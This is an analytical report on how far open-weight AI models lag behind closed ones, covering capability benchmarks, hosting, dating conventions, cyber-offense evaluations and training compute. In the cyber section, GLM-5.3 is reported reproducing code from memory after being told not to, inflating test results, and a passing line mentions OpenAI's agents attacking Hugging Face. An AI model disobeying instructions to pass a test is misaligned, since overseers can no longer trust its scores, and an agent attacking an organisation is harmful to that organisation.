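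If V4 Pro had an official score about that high, it would have matched several closed models from November 2025, a lag of 5 months. At lower scores that no open-weight model had yet reached, the lag would have been 8 or 9 months. The reply to these comments accepted this reasoning and said that, in the results so far, V4 Pro had shortened the gap less than expected. The private lag may therefore have been somewhat shorter than 8 to 10 months.

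### Whether private tests measure something different

The lag depends on how a test ranks the models, so a private test doesn't give a longer lag just because it is harder. Tuning can change the ranking, and so can testing skills that open-weight developers have worked on less.

WeirdML gives some of the longest lags. Models have to write working code for 19 tasks, and the best of five attempts counts in each run. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models on WeirdML by August 2025, eleven months after o1-preview came out. On the ECI, the best open-weight model that month was only about four months behind.

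The order of the open-weight models also differs between WeirdML and the ECI. In a later WeirdML ranking that Aigazine reported, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first among open-weight models and Kimi K2 Thinking second, with 42.1%. On the ECI, Kimi K2 Thinking is almost five points ahead of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot may have tuned its model to public tests more than OpenAI did, or gpt-oss-120b may be better at this kind of coding.

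METR's tests raise the same difficulty. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A comment on *How far behind are open models* puts Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon at 58 minutes, on par with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released 8.4 months earlier. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, VentureBeat wrote of open models "matching GPT-5-level reasoning", which would have put Kimi K2 Thinking only three months behind.

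DeepSeek's models also had longer lags on METR's tests than on the ECI. PulseAugur's *METR*, a summary of METR's reports, puts R1 level with GPT-4o, a model eight months older, on AI research tasks. R1's lag on the ECI was about one month. DeepSeek-V3 was level with the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its ability to work independently, a lag of six months, compared with 3.4 months on the ECI.

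But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model, also did unexpectedly badly on METR's tests. Its horizon was only 39 minutes, as the forum user tdko noted, compared with 90 minutes for o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. On the ECI, though, it is within a point of o3 and three points ahead of Claude Opus 4. Many people would have taken these scores as evidence of tuning if they had come from an open-weight model. METR's tasks seem to depend on a skill that varies widely even among closed models.

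METR's results can't show what has happened since then. Its results on its current tasks included no Chinese models when louismegatron, another forum user, compared American and Chinese models. METR also considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on those tasks.

Epoch AI's furniture test more clearly measures a different skill. Staff built three pieces of IKEA furniture, made some mistakes on purpose and took 60 photographs along the way. Xataka's *Tenemos un nuevo "benchmark" para la IA* reports that they sometimes kept building after a mistake so that it wouldn't always be in the last step. The model gets a photograph, the manual, a tool for enlarging the image and a Python interpreter, and has to find any incorrect step and explain the error.

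The best score on this test rose from 28% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to 80% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Kimi K3, the best open-weight model, was about seven months behind on the test but only about 4.4 months behind in general capability, according to ITHome. Visual reasoning is a more likely explanation for the difference than tuning, since some Chinese models are relatively weak at it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 can't accept images at all.

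The seven-month lag is also uncertain by more than two months in either direction. A score near 50% on 60 photographs has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, and the best closed score rose by about five points a month. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini* quotes Epoch AI's warning that results on so few photographs are weak evidence of how models perform on other physical tasks.

Kimi K3 is the clearest example of why private tests don't simply measure the true lag. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 1543 on AA-Briefcase, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574. AA-Briefcase is a fully private test of office work in which models prepare spreadsheets and other documents from thousands of files. Fable 5 came out 48 days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing K3's weights, and this 48-day lag is about half as long as the lag on the Progress Index.

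Kimi K3 did much worse in mathematics. The Decoder reports that it solved about 39% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark and a private one, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90%. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath can't explain Anthropic's scores, so most of this gap is probably real.

The choice of skill can therefore matter as much as whether the questions are private. In *How far behind are open models*, the lag was longest in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the data don't show how much of that lag came from the skill and how much from the private questions. The best evidence of tuning comes from public and private tests of the same skill. The software tests in Amazon's comparison come close to this, and GLM-5.3 kept up with GPT-5.5 only on the public one.

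Public tests probably understate the lag, but nobody has established that they understate it by four months. *How far behind are open models* speculates that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and depend less on benchmark scores. However, K3's result on AA-Briefcase, which imitates real office work, suggests the opposite.

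### Poor hosting of open-weight models

Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run a Chinese developer's open-weight model through a hosting company that promises not to store the data, instead of using the developer's own service. METR and WeirdML do this, as does Epoch AI for FrontierMath.

A bug in a hosting company's software can make an open-weight model's answers slightly worse, as can storing the weights with fewer digits, which some hosts do to save memory. Closed models rarely have this problem in tests because their developers run them. Bad hosting therefore makes the lag look longer than it is, especially on private benchmarks, and could account for part of the difference between private and public tests.

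Nobody seems to have measured how much bad hosting adds to the lag. At a growth rate of 14 ECI points a year, each point lost to bad hosting adds 26 days on average, but the effect can be much larger if the loss drops a model below a closed model's record score. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.7 points lower, it would have fallen just short of GPT-5, and its strict lag on release day would have been 256 days instead of 153.

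Testers can check for bad hosting by running the same public benchmark through several hosts and the developer's own service, then looking for a host whose scores are well below the others. The published ECI can't be used for this check because Epoch AI calculates one score for each model. Its entries for DeepSeek-V3.2 as served by DeepSeek and as served by the hosting company Fireworks therefore have the same score. The surest solution is to download the weights and run them, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

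### Open-weight models without scores

If a new open-weight model has no score, an older and weaker one represents the open frontier, and the lag looks longer than it is. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate had this problem because it lacked scores for gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2, which Epoch AI said were likely to beat the May version of DeepSeek-R1.

That expectation was wrong for gpt-oss-120b, which later scored 1.4 points below R1. The omission that mattered was Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking. The May 2026 scores show how much difference it would have made on 30 October 2025, the day Epoch AI published its estimate:

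| Best open-weight model counted | ECI | Score gap | Strict look-back lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 142.2 | 8.0 points | 7.2 months |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 145.8 | 4.4 points | 6.5 months |

Leaving out the Qwen model nearly doubles the score gap but adds only three weeks to the lag. Closed models passed the best open-weight scores with and without Qwen about three weeks apart, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and OpenAI released o3 in April. Leaving out a model can add much more to the lag when the best closed score is rising slowly.

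Closed models often get their scores sooner than open-weight models. Epoch AI's table labels its GPT-5.5 entries "pre-release", which suggests that Epoch AI tested the model before customers could use it. Some new tests include no open-weight models. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that Artificial Analysis tested nine models on a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026. All nine were closed, so nobody can calculate a lag from that test yet.

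Missing closed models instead make the lag look too short. If the first closed model to reach a level has no score, the count starts from a later one. A published lag is more reliable when the data include both the newest open-weight releases and the closed models that held the record at the start of the count.

### Announcement and release dates

OpenAI took 117 days to release o3 after announcing it, longer than Epoch AI's average lag of 3.5 months for 2023 to 2025.

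Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to match o3's ECI score, on 27 January 2026. The first-match lag is 286 days (9.4 months) if counted from o3's release, or 403 days (13.2 months) if counted from its announcement.

The longer figure assumes that o3 was as good in December as it was at its release in April. OpenAI could have improved the model in between, and the ECI score is for the released version.

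An open-weight model can also be dated too early, which shrinks the measured lag. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts 37 days from Fable 5 to Kimi K3, using the date when Moonshot offered K3 as a service. Counting to Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights would give 48 days.

Updated models cause a larger error. Epoch AI's October 2025 table lists both the date each version was released and the date the model was first published. For the May version of DeepSeek-R1, these are 28 May 2025 and 20 January 2025, the date of the original R1. The closed model to beat in that edition was o1, from 17 December 2024. The lag is 162 days using the version date but only 34 using the publication date, which is too early because DeepSeek made the improvement four months after the original release.

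### Closed models that few people can use

Some closed models have no general release date. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It belongs on a chart of what developers know how to build, dated April or earlier, but not on a chart of models that anyone can buy.

The choice of starting point could matter for later open-weight models. Raschka counts the 175-day lag of Amazon's Ergo from Claude Fable 5 in June. If Mythos Preview had already reached Ergo's level in April, the lag would be about two months longer.

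GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify because OpenAI released most, but not all, of its abilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get its most powerful cyber functions. The model's September release is a sensible date for a general index, since the public version can take nearly all the tests, but it is the wrong date for a cyber test that OpenAI's testers can run on the full version and customers can't reproduce on the public version.

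Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. This did not change Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at its release in November, because Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached Kimi's level in September. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could have widened the score gap on the day Kimi was released. It could also have lengthened later lags, if GPT-6.1 Astra had been the first closed model to reach a level that open-weight models match in the future.

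Delaying the release of a closed model can make open-weight models appear to catch up without improving. If a closed developer holds back a record-breaking model for two months, and no rival reaches the same level in the meantime, the measured lag at that level is two months shorter. Epoch AI cites unreleased models as one reason its estimate may understate the gap. For example, its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no ECI score.

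Leaving out restricted models is an error only if the lag is meant to measure what developers can build. Outsiders can rarely correct this error because they seldom know when a company first had a model it didn't release.

### Unequal thinking time and cost

A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it can do before answering. In the October 2025 edition of the ECI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without reasoning and 142.4 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning. At 14 points a year, that difference equals almost four months of progress.

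Comparing a closed model at its highest thinking effort with an open-weight model at a low one makes the measured lag too long, and the reverse makes it too short. More thinking doesn't always raise the score. GPT-5 scored 150.0 at medium effort and 148.5 at high effort in the same edition of Epoch AI's index, probably by chance. By May 2026, Epoch AI was giving each model a single score covering all its settings, which makes the index easier to use but doesn't show how much thinking produced the score.

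The cost of a test varies even more. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the average AA-Briefcase task cost about $0.04 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small open-weight model, and over $31 with Claude Fable 5. But Kimi K3, which is also open-weight, cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model that it beat, and took nearly an hour per task. A buyer with a fixed budget or a deadline might therefore find K3 further behind than its score suggests.

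louismegatron makes the case for comparing models at equal cost. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model given two attempts needs only a 29% chance of success on each to match a closed model that succeeds half the time in one. louismegatron finds, using METR's older results, that Chinese models could match their American rivals by running twice and still cost less. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* gives the same calculation but finds that two runs of Kimi K2 Thinking were not enough to match Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level.

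This probably overstates what a second attempt achieves. If a model always solves 29% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its success rate is still 29% after a second attempt. Real models fall somewhere between this case and fully independent attempts. Someone also has to recognise which attempt worked. This is easy for code with good tests but hard for a market analysis.

Benchmarks can score repeated attempts in opposite ways. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* distinguishes pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, which is often defined as requiring all k to succeed. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds half the time scores 75% on pass@2 and 25% on pass^2. Comparing a closed model's pass@2 score with an open-weight model's single-attempt score would make the lag look much longer than it is.

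The software around a model can make as much difference as the number of attempts. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which the company Robocurve used OpenAI's Astra to control robotic arms, with the task of standing three bottles upright. With new control software and the same model, the arms succeeded in ten out of ten attempts, up from five, and the average cost of AI processing per attempt fell from $164 to $13. Testers who build their software around closed models could put open-weight models at a similar disadvantage.

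### Checking a published lag

The table lists what to look for in a published estimate. The corrections can't be added together because some overlap. For example, the four-month correction for public questions already includes some effects of self-reported scores and bad hosting.

| If the estimate uses | The lag is probably | Size in known cases |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight developers' own scores | Too short | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 2 months by its developer's results, 8 by CAISI's, which also used other tests |
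| Public questions only | Too short | Up to 4 months in the 17-benchmark comparison |
| Open-weight models from an unchecked host | Too long | Not measured |
| A table without the newest open-weight models | Too long | 3 weeks in October 2025 |
| Announcement dates for closed models | Too long | 117 days for o3 |
| API dates for open-weight models | Too short | 11 days for Kimi K3 |
| Public closed models only, to show what developers can build | Too short | Unknown outside the companies |
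| Different thinking time for open and closed models | Too short or too long | Almost 4 months for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

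## The lag in cyber capability

AISI and CAISI measure the lag in cyberattack capability with tests they run themselves, so their estimates don't depend on developers' own scores. AISI's estimate of four to seven months comes from a study it published in July 2026, a few weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

### AISI's tests and results

AISI used two kinds of test. The first is a set of narrow tasks that each need a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. AISI used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with earlier results. It grades the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen of the 70 suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens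 per attempt, and its score was its average success rate.

The second kind is the cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model has to attack without human help. A range called "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model generally made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, and AISI averaged the number of steps it completed.

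AISI then looked for the closed model that performed most like each open-weight one:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| "The Last Ones" | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both ends of the four-to-seven-month range come from GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was further behind on the simulated network. It did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models for cyberattack, so DeepSeek's lag on that test was at least seven months.

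On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, although eight expert tasks are too few to reveal a small difference. On the simulated network, it kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. The network test is more like a real intrusion than the narrow tasks are, but AISI treats its results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

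AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. It also ran them through third-party hosting companies, which can lower scores. Both choices would make the lag look longer than it is. The token limit probably matters less on the narrow tasks, because the open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used all 96 tasks.

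The open-weight models were cheaper on the narrow tasks as well as on the long network runs. At the developers' advertised prices, on narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro could therefore make about 45 attempts for the price of one by Opus 4.5. The extra attempts help on tasks it sometimes solves, but not on tasks where it always gets stuck at the same point.

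### CAISI's cyber results

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro gives equal weight to five fields, only one of which is cyber. CAISI's results table for V4 Pro lists a single cyber benchmark, a set of 285 hacking challenges. V4 Pro scored 32%, level with GPT-5.4 mini and well below Opus 4.6 (46%) and GPT-5.5 (71%). The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and inferred the results for the rest.

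CAISI combines its results on a scale like chess ratings, where every 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro's overall rating is 800 and GPT-5.5's is 1,260, so GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. Unlike the ECI, CAISI's method treats all tasks as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones.

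CAISI's separate cyber result for GLM-5.2 agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks. CAISI found the model's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in cyber than in general capability, where it was six months behind.

CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, but no estimate of its lag. The model scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and 40.0% on Cybench, two cyber benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 66.7% and 46.9%, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than five months behind on both.

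### Kimi K3 and the token limit

The two institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had published its weights. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. One was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. A model has to build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The table combines the institutes' results with the more exact averages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

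| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitBench, flaws fully exploited | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| "The Last Ones", average steps | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Of the two open-weight models, Kimi K3 was clearly better, but it was still clearly below the frontier. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

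The institutes didn't convert these scores into months, but CAISI's previous results allow a rough estimate. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GPT-5.5 at 41% on ExploitBench, so Kimi K3 had not caught up with that model. GPT-5.5 would be 95 days old on the date Moonshot was due to publish Kimi K3's weights. But Kimi K3 had passed GLM-5.2, which CAISI considered level with Opus 4.6 in cyber capability, and Opus 4.6 would be 172 days old on that date. The lag was therefore probably between three and six months.

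This estimate is imprecise for two reasons. GLM-5.2 scored 21% in CAISI's first test and 24% in the joint one, so the two sets of results aren't exactly comparable. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' ratings are based on several kinds of task.

Some users objected that the limit of 100 million tokens held Kimi K3 back on the simulated network, because the model needs many tokens to make progress. The objection is reasonable, since token limits can greatly affect cyber results. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of cyber tasks models could handle, based on how long the tasks take humans. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex handled 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million.

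But GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so a higher limit could raise the scores of both open and closed models and leave the lag much the same. To find out, testers would have to run Kimi K3 and its closed rivals at several limits. Even if the limit explained the whole shortfall on the network, it would not explain why Kimi K3 failed to fully exploit any of the 41 flaws. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason for that weakness.

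### Four months or seven for GLM-5.3

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. CAISI and Epoch AI both consider it the strongest open-weight model for cyber up to that time, but they disagree about its lag. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that CAISI's parent agency estimated about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months.

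Epoch AI's figure comes from a cyber version of the ECI, described in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well models build exploits. The benchmarks include AISI's narrow tasks and simulated networks, so the index is not an independent check on AISI's results. Many of the other scores come from the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models.

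Epoch AI had to correct some of the benchmarks before combining them. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real flaws, but its makers estimate that only 60–70% can be fully exploited. Epoch AI therefore counts 65% as a perfect score. Without that adjustment, a model that had solved everything solvable would appear only moderately good in the index.

Much of the disagreement over GLM-5.3's lag may come from the jump that closed models made in April. An estimate of four months, counted back from the publication of the weights, reaches late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. An estimate of six to seven months reaches about February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex came out. If GLM-5.3 falls between those two generations, both estimates could fit the same score, because the lag is longer when counted from the last closed model it matched than from the first one still ahead of it.

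The benchmarks also differ, and that alone could change whether GLM-5.3 falls below or above the jump. In CAISI's July tests, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 41%, but GPT-5.5 led on the hacking challenges, 71% to 66%. An index that gives more weight to exploit building therefore makes the April frontier harder to match.

Anthropic's own account supports the shorter lag. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April, less than five months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. The Straits Times reports that, in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so its choice of tests deserves some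 caution.

GLM-5.3 looked weaker in simulations by the security firm Irregular, where it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing within days of GLM-5.3's weights, completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to. A test that checks only the final answer would count this as a success and make the lag look shorter than it is.

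### Finding flaws and exploiting them

In one test, the two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of a set of purpose-built web applications and gave seven models the same leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also averaged 86%.

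This result doesn't mean that the lag has disappeared. A Security tested no Anthropic models, ran each model only three times and used its own system of four cooperating agents. Public versions of closed models also have safeguards that can block cyber work. AISI and CAISI had these safeguards switched off for their capability tests.

The lag probably also depends on which skill is tested. Epoch AI found strong evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting known flaws, but much weaker evidence that it was better at finding flaws, which earlier models already did well. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already used other AI tools on their code, and Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Open-weight models have had less to catch up on in finding flaws if closed models have gained less there than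 in exploiting them.

### Whether the cyber lag has narrowed

The best evidence that the lag has narrowed is AISI's comparison with its own earlier tests. Open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models. On the narrow tasks, the lag fell to five months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and four for GLM-5.2. AISI chose the 70 tasks to allow comparisons over time, and CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model using different tests.

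The evidence of a change is weaker for long attacks, because GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on the simulated network is within the old range of six to ten months. The 2025 results were also internal, and the newer ones cover only two open-weight models, so one unusually good release could account for much of the change.

Other estimates don't show the lag steadily shrinking. In a study that covered closed models up to February 2026, Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind. It also found that the length of task closed models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long. The later estimates for GLM-5.3, about four months and six to seven months, are no shorter than AISI's for GLM-5.2.

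AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gave a lag of four to eight months, but AISI took that figure from external data, so it can't serve as a midpoint between the two sets of AISI's own tests. The lag on short cyber tasks probably narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and nobody has shown that it has narrowed since.

AISI says its study supports no conclusions about other capabilities. Existing estimates support this caution, because they differ on whether the cyber lag is longer or shorter than the general one. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in cyber and by an average of four months on its general index, though the two figures cover different periods. A government worried about biological weapons, for example, would therefore need separate tests for that field.

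### What defenders can do with the time

The lag gives defenders time to fix flaws only until the weights are published. Nobody can recall published weights, so a flaw still unfixed at release stays exposed to anyone with a copy of the model until defenders fix it.

Anthropic tried to use this lag to help defenders by giving some organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Higher spending on the search may explain part of the rise, but defenders still found many flaws before GLM-5.3 was released.

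After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working exploits for Firefox flaws whose fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. Software makers can respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them. Defenders can also use open-weight models, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

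"The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive tools. AISI later built a harder network, Zero Energy, with several layers of protection and no planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two closed models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of Zero Energy in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

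The network still had no security team to respond, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he advised organisations to reassess their risks.

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warned against this kind of forecast after the April jump, and the dispute over GLM-5.3 shows why. Almost five months after Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tests suggested that GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it, while Epoch AI's index still placed GLM-5.3 at about the level of February.

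## The lag in training compute

The lag in training compute can be measured with the same two-staircase chart by plotting compute instead of test scores on the vertical axis. Until mid-2024, the lag in compute was about as long as the lag in capability. The two have since diverged, and the best open-weight models of early 2026 used less training compute than GPT-4 did in 2023.

### How analysts estimate compute

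Developers of closed models rarely publish the number of operations they used, so analysts calculate it in one of two ways. The first needs the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) go into the model's prediction, and about four go into working out how to adjust the weights. For DeepSeek-V2, Epoch AI multiplied 21 billion weights by 8.1 trillion tokens and by six, which gives 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

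Those 21 billion are only the active weights. DeepSeek-V2 is a sparse model, also called a mixture of experts, which divides its weights into groups and uses a few groups for each token. The idle weights aren't used in the calculations for that token, so they don't add to training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking has 235 billion weights, of which only 22 billion are active, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model of the same size, which uses every weight for every token, would have needed 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on the same text.

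The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, which is below 100% because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this method to RoseTTAFold, a program for predicting protein structures that academics trained for four weeks on 64 Nvidia chips. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the result is 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% it would be a third higher.

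Both methods depend on facts that closed developers usually keep secret. Epoch AI knew that Zhipu had trained GLM-4, a 2024 model, on ten trillion tokens, but found nothing about the model's size. The formula gives Epoch AI's estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP if the model has 200 billion weights. A model half that size would have needed half the compute. The estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1 is based on the assumptions that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute.

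Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates by confidence. It rates its estimate for GPT-4 "likely" and those for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative". Its May 2026 table has no estimates for the six models that held the record among closed models between November 2025 and May 2026. Estimates for open-weight models are more reliable because anyone can count the weights in a published file, although the number of training tokens still usually comes from the developer.

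### The compute lag up to 2024

Epoch AI's estimates give these first-match lags in compute:

| Closed model | Released | FLOP | First open-weight model with as much compute | Released | FLOP | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 4.3 × 10²³ | 23 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 16 months |

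A November 2024 report by Cottier and colleagues put the compute lag at about 15 months. A rough calculation in a comment on *things that confuse me about the current ai market* implies 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1-405B, which agrees with the estimates for those models.

The strict capability lag behind GPT-4 is also sixteen months, so at the time compute looked like a reasonable substitute for test results, which were less complete. But DeepSeek-V2 was already an exception, having come within 0.3 ECI points of GPT-4 two months before Llama 3.1-405B, with a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.

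### The break after Llama 3.1

The exception became the rule in 2025. The compute estimates and ECI scores in this table come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition.

| Model | Weights | Released | FLOP | Label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | closed | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | likely | 142.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | open | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 142.2 |
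| Grok 4 | closed | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | open | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.8 |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | likely | 148.2 |

All four open-weight models used between a fifth and about a quarter of GPT-4's compute but scored at least 16 points higher than GPT-4. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the compute, and neither model's compute estimate is speculative.

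Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was trained with 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of GPT-4's compute and about a quarter of Llama 3.1-405B's. Closed models had passed V4 Pro's compute by March 2023 at the latest, so its look-back lag in compute was at least 37 months. Estimates of its capability lag range from two to eight months.

The size of the compute gap in 2025 depends on which closed model is taken as the frontier. GPT-5 used an estimated 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 used an estimated 86 times as much. But Grok 4 scored lower than both, and Epoch AI suspects that it was inefficient for its size. Even among closed models, then, the one trained with the most compute is not necessarily the best. Epoch AI finds that the compute gap between open-weight models and the frontier has grown, though not dramatically, while the capability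 lag has stayed roughly constant.

### What a tenfold compute gap costs in months

One reason for the difference between the two lags is that capability rises only with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues measured the relationship in three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same algorithms and data for models of different sizes, so the differences in capability come mainly from compute. They fitted

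C = k × ln(F) + b

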